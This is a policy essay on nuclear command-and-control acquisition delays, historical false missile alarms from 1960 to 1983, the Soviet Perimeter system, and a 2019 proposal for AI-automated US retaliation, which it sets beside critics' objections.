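The best-known piece of old nuclear equipment in the United States is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, a network that carries launch messages to nuclear forces. GAO told Congress in 2016 that it ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force planned to replace the disks by the end of September 2017 but finished in June 2019, about 21 months late. It is unclear how much of the delay went to testing. The delay matters less than the decades before it, when the Air Force kept using the disks and, for most of that time, had no replacement to test. Some officers also thought the old network was safer because it was isolated from the internet, so part of the wait may have been a choice.

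The causes of delay are better documented for the first geosynchronous Next-Gen OPIR satellite. Lockheed Martin completed it in January 2026, four months late. Testers had found many anomalies in the payload's flight software, and the company responsible added staff and tested around the clock to avoid a longer slip. This kind of delay would support the argument for slow acquisition, because people used the time to find and work on faults. A crowded launch schedule then caused a further delay, which does not help anyone learn how the warning software fails. As of July 2026, GAO expected a launch no earlier than October, seven months later than the plan it had reported a year before.

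The third system is the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), which connects command posts to the military's hardened communications satellites. The Air Force hired Boeing to develop the terminals in 2002, then in 2014 chose Raytheon to produce the command post version instead. The first satellite launched in August 2010. In February 2024, General Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress that the satellites were all in place while the command post terminals were "nearing fully-fielded status". Some of these years went to real engineering difficulties, but changing companies is at best a slow way to find faults, since much of what testers learn about one design may not apply to the next.

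| System | Planned | Actual, or latest plan | Known cause of delay | Did the delay teach anything about safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-message network, new storage | September 2017 | June 2019 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Next-Gen OPIR, first satellite built | September 2025 | January 2026 | Includes faults found in software tests | Yes, in part |
| Next-Gen OPIR, first launch | March 2026 | October 2026 or later | Crowded launch schedule | No |
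| FAB-T command post terminals | For use with satellites in orbit from 2010 | Nearly complete in February 2024 | Technical problems and a change of company | In part |

Three cases are weak evidence for a general conclusion. The causes of delay can be clearly separated only for the satellite, which was held up longer by the wait for a rocket than by delays in its own construction.

The B-52 provides two more examples. It is part of the nuclear forces, not NC3, but the Air Force manages both under the same rules. The bomber's new engines will enter formal development nearly two years late, partly because design tests showed that air flowed unevenly into the engine. Engineers had to redesign the inlet, and they resolved the problem in June 2025. The program was technically ready by October 2025, but the Air Force delayed the start again to study whether it could afford the engines.

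Production of the new B-52 radar will begin nearly 31 months late, yet the Air Force plans to make the production decision after very little flight testing. Officials blame the delay on long waits for radars, late parts for a test laboratory, and kits that were more complex than expected. Program officials defend the limited testing by saying the radar is a mature design already used on fighters. GAO's past work suggests that starting production before a full system has been tested much often leads to expensive rework.

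The radar fits a wider pattern. GAO found that delays caused by immature technology, faulty software or poor test results had reduced the time left for later steps. Programs tend to keep the promised date, and operational testing comes near the end, so an early delay can leave less time for testing. This conflicts with the third premise's assumption that a longer schedule gives testers more time.

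Staff shortages make idle waiting more likely. Of the 48 programs GAO asked, 40 reported trouble with their acquisition workforce. One office lost 38 percent of its core staff in the year to December 2025 and replaced only a third of them. Another reported that a new employee from outside government needs eight months to a year to get hired, receive a security clearance and learn enough to be useful. An office this short of staff may well take longer to review a test report without learning more from it.

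### Faults that testing did catch

Still, the process finds dangerous faults, and anyone arguing for faster acquisition has to take them seriously. POGO cites the M16 rifle as a warning. Soldiers received it without adequate testing, before DOT&E existed, and it failed in combat.

Recent operational tests have caught problems too. DOT&E judged a new Navy radar-jamming pod unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable, FlightGlobal reports. In the same tests, the pod jammed the test threats as well as its predecessor did, and sometimes better, so it could have passed a laboratory test of jamming power alone. An AI warning tool could similarly score well on recorded data and then break down during a long shift.

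The example closest to nuclear command is OCX, a new ground system for controlling GPS satellites. Hays notes that these satellites also carry most of the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so a failure in their control system could affect NC3. The Space Force accepted OCX from its maker, Raytheon, in July 2025. Testers then found extensive problems when they connected it to the rest of the GPS system. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancellation late that year, and the Space Force ended the program in April 2026. The old control system stays in use and will get upgrades.

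OCX offers evidence for both sides. People who trust the process can say that testing kept a bad system from taking over satellites that armies, airlines and nuclear detection depend on. But by then the program had run for over 13 years and cost more than $7 billion. GAO had reported in 2019 that the program was not using feedback from its users and that its list of unaddressed issues was growing. The decisive evidence came from a few months of testing with the other GPS equipment. The earlier years of work had not removed the faults, and some might have been found much sooner if testers had connected a smaller version earlier. OCX is far from unique, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the costliest programs since 1990 have wasted billions of dollars while often failing to deliver anything usable.

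### Testing without the waiting

If a few months of testing can do what thirteen years did not, the military could in principle keep the tests and cut most of the delay. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Department of Defense, made a similar recommendation, calling on the department to move beyond testing tied to the acquisition process and toward continuous testing that extends into training and operations. For equipment that changes after fielding, this would provide more scrutiny than a slow program with one large test at the end.

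GAO recommends moving some of the scrutiny earlier. It argues that programs should begin with technology that already works and develop the immature parts separately, so that one unproven component doesn't delay everything else. The F-15EX fighter entered a rapid fielding program with mature technology and reached full production within five years. It benefited greatly from being an updated version of an existing aircraft, an advantage that nuclear warning software using AI would not have.

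The main objection is that faster programs often get less testing in practice. Guidance recommends that rapid prototyping programs complete certain cybersecurity assessments before they move to another pathway, but only four of 19 had done so or planned to. The B-52 engine program, which is already late, carries the same risk. The Air Force plans to award contracts covering 69 percent of the fleet before operational testing ends, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Scales Back B-52 Radar Upgrade Program, Plans New Engine Testing*. FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E does not expect operational tests of a new Navy anti-radar missile until after the Navy has declared it ready for use. Only one of the missile's three test firings in fiscal year 2025 succeeded.

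These cases are evidence against skipping tests, but they don't show that tests need twelve years. They also show that a slow schedule doesn't guarantee testing. The number of slower, major programs completing key cybersecurity assessments on time also fell in the past year. Officials can buy most of a fleet, or declare a missile operational, before operational testing is finished.

Some scrutiny takes calendar time that no reform can remove. The polar Next-Gen OPIR program began in 2018 and expects its first operational capability in 2030, about 18 months after the first launch. Those 18 months, about an eighth of the total, allow the Space Force to check the satellite in orbit before accepting it. A warning sensor probably does need testing through a full year of changing sunlight and weather. Engineers spend the rest of the time designing and building the satellites and testing them on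 the ground, but software does not need most of those steps. An AI tool that analyses data from existing sensors could be tested much faster than a satellite, provided that testers have suitable data and know what would count as passing.

### Can the rules handle machine learning?

The steps above work best for a system whose designers can say in advance exactly what it should do, and which then stays the same. Officials write the requirements early, the company builds to them, and testers check the result against them. Even ordinary security standards can change before this process ends. The polar satellite program does not plan to adopt zero trust, a newer approach to cybersecurity in which a network verifies every user and device, because officials fixed the program's requirements before the standard existed. The program maintains that other controls will give similar protection.

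Machine learning strains this arrangement further, because learned models need retraining after they enter service. Hays writes that nuclear certification has traditionally covered closed systems end-to-end, and that the military is now fielding networks of commercial and military satellites faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. Some of these satellites may contribute to NC3 without being certified. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to lower-quality data from such satellites, when a SBIRS detection alone might be enough to wake the president. AI software that combines both kinds of data would have to weight them every time it ran.

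The commander of STRATCOM has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018 and has an office to coordinate it, but Hays thinks too many responsibilities still belong to other organizations. This division could slow the adoption of AI, since each organization may object to a change. It could also let AI in without proper checks, because no one is responsible for the whole chain. If one service retrains a model that sorts sensor data and another runs the command center that depends on it, each might assume that the other has checked the new version.

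Hays's most serious finding is that no body has both the legal power and the duty to certify AI for use in NC3. Hays writes that existing oversight was not designed for systems that can give different results from the same input, change over time and need continuous checking. Hays once advised the Pentagon on space policy and is well placed to judge, though the certification rules are classified and may cover more than outsiders can see. Hays proposes a national certification authority that would set minimum standards, oversee independent tests, and require recertification whenever a model or the conditions of its use changed significantly. Hays also suggests running several independently trained AI systems and showing officers where they disagree, which would help with errors peculiar to one model but much less with a mistake in training data that they all shared.

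Until such a body exists, officials who receive a learned model for certification will have to refuse it or judge it by rules written for other kinds of systems. Refusing it would protect nuclear command for as long as officials kept refusing, but approving it under the old rules would give little protection, even if the model had taken twelve years to reach certification.

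## What past false alarms show about slow procurement and old equipment

The best public evidence on the fourth premise, that the old equipment is no more dangerous in the meantime, comes from false alarms. Historians know four in some detail. The moon set off an American radar in 1960, NORAD's computers falsely showed attacks in 1979 and 1980, and sunlight caused a Soviet satellite to report missiles in 1983. In each case the military might have put the equipment into service too early, bought it too slowly or kept it too long.

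### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The Air Force proposed a chain of radars to detect Soviet missiles in June 1955, then shelved the idea because it would cost about $1.3 billion. Within weeks of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Air Force had a new requirement. Planners wanted radars that would work in all weather and reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere.

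Work on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) then went very fast, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force account. At the first site, near Thule in Greenland, crews sometimes built systems that engineers were still developing. The plans for Thule included huge fixed antennas to search the sky with two fan-shaped beams, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and steerable radars to track whatever crossed them. The tracking radars would also have reduced false alarms, but the Air Force left them out of the first phase to save money. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, adds that the Air Force had to settle for a limited capability to stay near its target dates.

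The Thule radar reached initial operational capability at the start of October 1960. On 5 October the moon rose into the radar's view, and the alarm level at NORAD went to five, the highest level at the time. The moon is about 80 times as far away as the radar's estimated range, and the designers evidently had not planned for an echo from it.

NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. The echo was also far too slow for a missile. It took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one, while a missile's whole flight to the United States would have taken 33 to 46 minutes. Ray does not record how long the alert lasted. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats a well-known story that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but neither official history mentions that figure in its account of the episode.

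Engineers soon found a way to keep moon echoes out of the computer. They then had to deal with false alarms from vehicles driving near the antennas, from test equipment and, until July 1961, from orbiting satellites. Thule was not officially ready for manual operation until 31 December 1960, and tests of its first tracking radar ran until the end of 1961.

This is the clearest case of early fielding, but waiting another year with the radar switched off would not have exposed the problem with the moon, because engineers had to run the radar to find it. They could have done so for a few weeks without connecting it to NORAD's alarm, at little risk. The Air Force was in a hurry because it had no other radar network for detecting long-range missiles. It was in that position partly because it had shelved the project for more than two years.

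### A simulated attack on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command centers showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records with commentary, calls that a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its working computers, and the simulated attack somehow crossed into the live warning display. Nobody could reproduce the failure. Four months later, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

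PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the underground crews who controlled Minuteman missiles received preliminary warnings and that at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* puts the scare at six minutes, while a later National Security Archive posting dates NORAD's assessment to eight minutes after the missiles appeared. NORAD officers told a visiting senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

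Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was one minute from calling Carter when an aide rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. This famous story about the alarm may belong to a different night, since Kimball (2019) places Brzezinski's night-time phone call in June 1980.

NORAD was testing on live computers because its request for a separate test computer had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military built a $16 million test center away from the working system. Approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee. The center began working in September 1980. The military could evidently buy a safeguard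 quickly, but it did so only after an alarm had frightened people.

### A chip that wrote the number 2, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centers to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a faulty component in the small computer that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

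A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon 200. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown gave President Carter the timings in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and after twelve minutes the Pentagon's showed 200. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and this led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

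The same fault had put false numbers on two screens for about six seconds on 28 May. It returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the computers in the same configuration to find the cause. A software trap that engineers had added after 3 June failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

Officers recognized the error because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and the command centers were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own missile-warning display stayed clear because its data came by another route. This helped NORAD's staff judge the warning false, but it also kept them from seeing what they were sending to everyone else.

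NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Engineers then changed the line-check messages so that they no longer resembled an attack warning, added error checks, and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

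The evidence that worn-out equipment was to blame is thin. Brown told Carter that tests could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. The message format was a design mistake that would have been just as dangerous in a new machine.

More worrying, NORAD knew little about such errors, and in that respect the system was still premature. Its spokesmen told the senators that false data from its own computers or communications might appear two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

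Officials also disagreed on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater said the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and taken only reversible steps. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since sending bombers into the air by mistake would have been a premature reaction but far from an attack.

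### Were NORAD's computers too old?

The 1979 and 1980 false alarms are usually blamed on NORAD's outdated computers, which were still in use because their replacement had been slow and badly specified. This explanation is mostly true but wrong on one important point.

The replacement, called 427M, was slow. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traces the program to 1968 and finds that its initial operational capability had slipped from 1976 to November 1981. A typical competitive upgrade took about 64 months, but 427M was going to take 155. The buying stage took the normal 34 months. Most of the overrun came from converting the software, which took 69 months when 12 was typical.

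The computers were also badly specified. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told NORAD to use the standard computers chosen for the military's worldwide command system. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), NORAD had concluded that these machines would be inadequate. They were not designed to process events as they happened, and working around this cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources. Because the computers lacked capacity, NORAD postponed 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. It also had to track most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit with a less accurate method than it had planned. Eight contractors worked on the 427M program under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD.

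But the computers involved in the false alarms belonged to the replacement system, 427M, not the outdated equipment it replaced. GAO's timetable implies that 427M's equipment became operational around September 1979, roughly two months before the simulated attack appeared and nine months before the chip failed. After eleven years, NORAD was relying on an unfinished system, with testing due to continue until November 1981. The system was also dated, because its computers had arrived around the end of 1973 and were nearly six years old when they entered service.

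Hart and Goldwater thought the government's rules for buying computers were partly to blame for this situation. NORAD had to follow the same procedures as an office buying payroll computers, and most equipment was obsolete before anyone used it. The senators did not claim that the rules had caused the false alarms, but Representative Jack Brooks read their report that way and asked GAO to investigate. Brooks had a stake in the answer because the rules came from the Brooks Act of 1965.

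GAO concluded that the acquisition process had nothing to do with the false alerts, but by that it meant only the procurement laws and regulations. It blamed procedural errors and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. The refusal to fund a test computer was also an acquisition decision, and it led fairly directly to the 1979 alarm.

The later record is more favourable to old equipment. NORAD planned to replace 427M by 1988, but GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of five modernization programs was operational after almost eight years of development. In 1991 GAO reported that the Air Force was postponing some requirements to stay within its near-term cost and schedule goals. The old warning system therefore stayed in use long after its planned replacement date. Its false events had not stopped by 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. But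 the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, wrote in the early 1990s that the failures after 1980 had not triggered alert measures. The worst known period for 427M was its first year. Engineers later repaired the faults, and crews learned to distrust a single display.

A less famous alarm is better evidence against keeping old equipment. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a rocket body falling from orbit and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. The report led to one of only four threat assessment conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The radar belonged to a network of converted air-defence radars that the Air Force built as a stopgap in the 1960s. The Air Force's inspector general later judged two of the nine warning programs he had reviewed to be failures, this type of radar and 427M. The radar had never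 worked satisfactorily, so age was not really the problem. The Air Force kept it in use until a better one was ready, and replacing it sooner might have prevented the alarm.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system showed one American missile launch, then four more. Tension between the two countries was high, and the Soviet Union had added the satellites to its nuclear command system only that year.

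Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the probable cause. Soviet designers had the satellites view the American missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted infrared light. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the satellite Cosmos 1382, a missile field in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds probably reflected sunlight straight into the sensors. More false launches appeared as different clouds caught the light.

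Petrov judged the warning false mainly because he thought the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellite technology and that ground radars showed nothing unusual. Petrov recalled that about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. His main reason depended on luck, because it would have been much weaker if the clouds had produced a hundred false launches.

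Engineers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to *Nuclear Near Miss* on Johnson's Russia List. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet satellites' hardware "had been rushed into service and had flaws". Some accounts go further than the evidence supports and hold that the military put the satellites on duty despite known defects. Forden and colleagues do not show that anyone knew about the flaws beforehand, and they describe the reflections as unexpected. Petrov's doubts suggest that at least one user thought the system immature, but they do not show that he knew sunlight could imitate a missile.

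The system was still premature, and a longer trial might have helped. But the fault occurred only in a particular season, with the satellite in a particular position and high cloud over the right part of Montana, so even a full year of testing could have missed it.

### Opposite lessons from the same alarms

| Alarm | Time in use beforehand | Duration | What exposed it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
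| Greenland radar, 1960 | Less than a week | Unclear (20 minutes between beams) | No predicted impacts | Filter for moon echoes |
| NORAD test data, 1979 | About two months | Six to eight minutes | Probably the lack of launches on other systems | Separate test center |
| NORAD chip, 3 June 1980 | About nine months | 32 minutes | Clear sensors, inconsistent numbers | Checks on outgoing messages |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Less than a year | About 23 minutes | Too few missiles, clear radar | New software and a second viewing angle |

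All four false alarms came from equipment in its first year of use. This is the best evidence that rushed fielding causes false alarms, and therefore that delay helps. Opponents of AI in missile warning could reasonably argue that the old equipment is past its dangerous first year and that a new AI system would begin another.

The same record gives much weaker support to slow procurement. NORAD's computers took eleven years to enter service and still failed within months, because those years were spent converting software for unsuitable machines. A fairly short delay for a trial of the warning systems, before their alarms reached commanders, would have helped in Greenland and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

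People who draw the opposite lesson, that outdated equipment causes false alarms and delay does harm, can cite Mount Hebo and the missing test computer. Old equipment can also be dangerous without causing a false alarm. A computer without enough capacity may leave a warning task undone, and an unreliable power supply may shut it down when it is most needed. GAO had been asking for better power at NORAD's command center for years, and in 1985 the uninterruptible supply had still not arrived. Failures like these endanger the "always" half of the "always/never" requirement. They also get less public attention than false alarms, which makes old equipment look safer than it is.

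False alarms can also weaken the "always" half. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command centers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

### Can an opponent attack the old equipment?

Opponents can also deliberately make old equipment fail. *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019) argues that the United States has neglected its nuclear command system and should redesign it completely. Lowther, who had recently helped design courses for the Air Force's NC3 center, lists cyber operations, electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics), stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons as threats to the system. These threats could also leave leaders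 with too little time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders before the system fails.

Only part of this argument counts against keeping old equipment. Lowther doubts that modernizing the present systems would solve the problem either, because faster weapons leave less time for a decision regardless of the computers' age. Cyber attack is a better test, because old equipment may have an advantage there.

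Defenders of old, isolated equipment usually reply that it is hard to hack, as some officers did about the floppy-disk launch network. A remote attacker cannot easily reach a computer with no connection to outside networks, and few people now know how to write malicious code for a machine from the 1970s. A modern replacement would probably contain far more software from more suppliers.

I think this reply is right about isolation but overstates the benefit of age. A new computer can be isolated too, if the military is willing to give up the convenience of connecting it. Old equipment often loses its isolation when engineers link it to newer systems, and it may then lack modern defences. Isolation also doesn't protect against an electromagnetic pulse, jamming or an insider, and it doesn't prevent accidental errors like the one that put false missile warnings on SAC's screens in 1980.

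### How far the evidence goes

Four alarms from three warning systems are too few to estimate a failure rate, and historians chose to study them because they were dramatic. There is no comparable public record for the older NORAD computers that 427M replaced, so no one can say whether they were more or less prone to false alarms.

Secrecy further weakens the sample of known false alarms. The public did not learn of Petrov's alarm until the 1990s, or of the 28 May 1980 alarm until officials released Brown's memo. In 2012 the National Security Archive was still trying to get NORAD's report on the 1979 alarm. Official accounts also conflict. GAO's report lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980, but a White House memo from that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level.

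None of the four cases involved machine learning, which could change how easily people recognize a false alarm. In 1960, 1980 and 1983 the false attack had an obvious oddity, such as missing impact points, numbers that didn't match or too few missiles. The simulated attack of 1979 was meant to look real, and it set off perhaps the widest response of the four. An AI program that combined data from many sensors could make a similarly convincing error and show the same false picture on every screen. Officers could still catch it through dual phenomenology, but only if they could see each sensor's readings as well as the combined result.

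Machine learning might also have prevented some of the alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Such software might have rejected the slow-moving moon or the rocket body over Oregon. It would not have helped with the faulty chip, which corrupted the messages after the computers had analysed the sensor data. A simple check that the numbers NORAD sent matched its own data would have caught that error.

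## Automatic retaliation and the decision to keep humans in control

In all four false alarms above, people decided how to respond to each warning. According to the fifth premise, slow acquisition kept machines from making that decision. The Soviet Union is the best test, because its engineers had the technology for automatic nuclear retaliation by the early 1980s. The American military had most of the parts even earlier.

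### How Perimeter works

Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", is a Soviet system for ordering a nuclear counterattack after an American strike has killed or cut off the country's leaders. It began as a radio project. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, an anonymous account, traces it to the fear that jamming or a first strike would stop launch orders from reaching missile crews. Designers proposed a rocket with a powerful transmitter that could broadcast the orders from above if command posts on the ground failed.

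Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who worked on command systems. *mad science dead man hand* (2009), a blog's copy of a magazine article that draws on Yarynich, gives the sequence. Perimeter is normally dormant. A senior official switches it on during a crisis, and it then works through a chain of conditions:

1. Ground sensors check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
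2. If the sensors find them, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff in Moscow still work.
3. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because someone with authority is presumably alive.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker, whatever their rank.
5. If the crew decides to launch, command missiles leave hardened silos and radio coded orders to the surviving weapons as they fly over the country.

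After the official turns the switch, the crew makes the only human decision, with very little information to go on. The crew cannot reach Moscow, and its reports of the explosions come from the same sensors whose readings triggered its authority to launch. Crew members could still refuse or wait, but nobody outside the Russian military knows how much freedom their instructions allow.

Many descriptions of the system leave out its crew. RSN's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes flashes and a surge in radioactivity leading straight to the launch of every remaining missile. According to both Yarynich and an article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, the system hands the decision to a lower-level official. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the system "semiautomated", which is about right.

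Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an unconfirmed warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning turned out to be true. This would have helped with a false alarm like Petrov's, which was caused by sunlight on clouds, because Perimeter also checked for the ground shaking that a nuclear strike on Moscow would produce. The benefit depended on leaders choosing to wait. The system did not deter the Americans, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and it became known only after the Soviet collapse.

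By the usual chronology, the Soviet government ordered the work in August 1974 and engineers first flew a command missile in December 1979. In November 1984 they tested the whole chain of transmission, using the signal from a command missile flown from one test range to launch an unarmed intercontinental missile from another. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, a little over ten years after the work began, which is close to GAO's eleven-year average for a major American program. Slow acquisition postponed Perimeter but still delivered the system Soviet leaders had asked for.

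### The version without a crew

Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic launch system with no crew. Hines (1995) collected testimony on this from retired officers and engineers soon after the Cold War in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich, whom fellow generals regarded as perhaps the most credible authority on General Staff thinking, recalled that the military had considered such a system but decided it was too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, recalled that officials in charge of the defence industry supported the designers, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, rejected the idea on the advice of General-Colonel Varfolomei Korobushin of the missile forces.

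In his own interview, however, Korobushin described a system that leaders would activate only in a crisis and that would launch the remaining missiles automatically when sensors registered light, radiation and pressure. He may have been describing Perimeter and left out the crew, as many later accounts do, or Surikov may have been wrong about what the Soviet Union eventually fielded. The interviewees were recalling secret decisions from about ten years earlier and had reputations to protect. Yarynich's description of a duty crew makes the rejection more likely but does not prove it.

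If the military did reject the crewless version, acquisition had little to do with it. The sensors and command missiles already existed, and the 1984 test had shown that a missile could launch on a radio signal, so removing the crew would have been a fairly small engineering step. The generals refused, apparently because they did not trust a machine with the decision.

Perimeter is probably still in use. The commander of Russia's missile forces said it was on "combat duty" in 2011, RSN reports. Viktor Yesin, chief of staff of those forces in the 1990s, said in 2018 that it was working and had "even been improved", according to The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"*. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a translated news agency report of the same interview, calls the system modernized. None of these reports explains whether the improvements affected the crew's role, which matters most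 here.

### An American rocket with people at both ends

The United States built a similar rocket earlier. The Emergency Rocket Communications System entered interim service in 1963, and from 1967 the Air Force carried its transmitters on Minuteman missiles in Missouri. A launch crew would record an order from the national command into the transmitter and fire the missile. The transmitter would then broadcast the order for up to about half an hour to bombers, submarines and missile crews within range. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

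The main difference from Perimeter was that the American rocket broadcast its message to people, who had to check that it was authentic and then carry it out, whereas the Soviet rocket could signal the missiles directly. The American system also had no sensors or conditions of its own, because somebody in authority had to decide to send the order. To make sure somebody would be alive to do so, the Air Force kept a general airborne in a command aircraft around the clock from 1961 to 1990.

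By the 1980s, American satellites could detect nuclear explosions, so the military had the sensors and rockets for a system like the Soviet Perimeter, but it never connected them. The simplest explanation is that it preferred to keep people in charge, though the United States also had less need for such a system because it had submarines at sea and a general in an airborne command post.

### The 2019 proposal for an American system

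In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology urged the United States to consider automating its nuclear response. Their argument, which Air University reprinted as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, has four steps.

Lowther and McGiffin begin with how much faster a nuclear attack can now arrive. Bombers in the 1950s took hours, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They quote a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also cite stealthy cruise missiles and glide vehicles that can manoeuvre around defences.

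O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons change less than this suggests. Over a long flight, a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time, although its target is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast have threatened Washington for decades. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes, so the six-minute warning would require a launch from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the United States. Six minutes is still less warning than a submarine's ballistic missile gives, but only targets within that range would face it.

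The second step, which Lowther repeated in the later article, is that modernized equipment may still be too slow. Much depends on what the United States needs to do in those minutes. O'Brien pointed out that submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so the United States could still retaliate after the first explosions. Lowther and McGiffin answer in effect that the orders might not get through, since an attack could kill the president and damage the command system.

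Lowther and McGiffin then compare three options and find serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept the deaths from that strike. It could attack pre-emptively when intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could place its own fast missiles near Russia and China to frighten them into arms control. O'Brien thought they had overlooked cheaper remedies, such as more mobile command posts, sealed letters of instruction for submarine captains, and in-flight refueling for the next presidential aircraft so that the president could stay airborne longer.

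Finally, Lowther and McGiffin propose an AI that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They acknowledge that AI fails in many ways, and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play the way a program learned the board game Go. O'Brien adds that Go players can always see where the stones are, whereas an enemy would feed the system false data before a war and destroy its sensors during one. If designers made the AI cautious enough to ignore doubtful data, it would be no faster than the people it replaced.

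The proposal goes further than Perimeter, as Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge.

| | Perimeter | Emergency Rocket Communications System | 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior human step | Leaders switch it on in a crisis | A commander decides to send an order | The president approves responses in advance |
| What leads to a launch | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | The commander's order | The AI's assessment of an incoming attack |
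| Last human decision | Duty crew in a bunker | Crews who receive the order | The president, possibly long before the attack |

Perimeter responds only to explosions, so a false warning from a satellite or radar cannot set it off. An American AI built to retaliate before missiles land would have to act on warning alone. The false warnings caused by the moon in 1960, the simulated attack in 1979 and the faulty chip in 1980 could each have triggered it, unless it had caught the errors as the officers did. Testing the AI on such cases would be sensible, but passing would prove little about how it would handle errors that nobody has seen yet.

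Critics of the proposal accepted some uses of AI in nuclear matters. O'Brien expected it to be essential in intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had a photograph of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and another of it unloading in Cuba, but did not connect the two until January 1963. If software had connected them in time, President Kennedy would have known that warheads had probably reached the island. O'Brien thought AI should assist the people who make decisions but never make the decisions itself.

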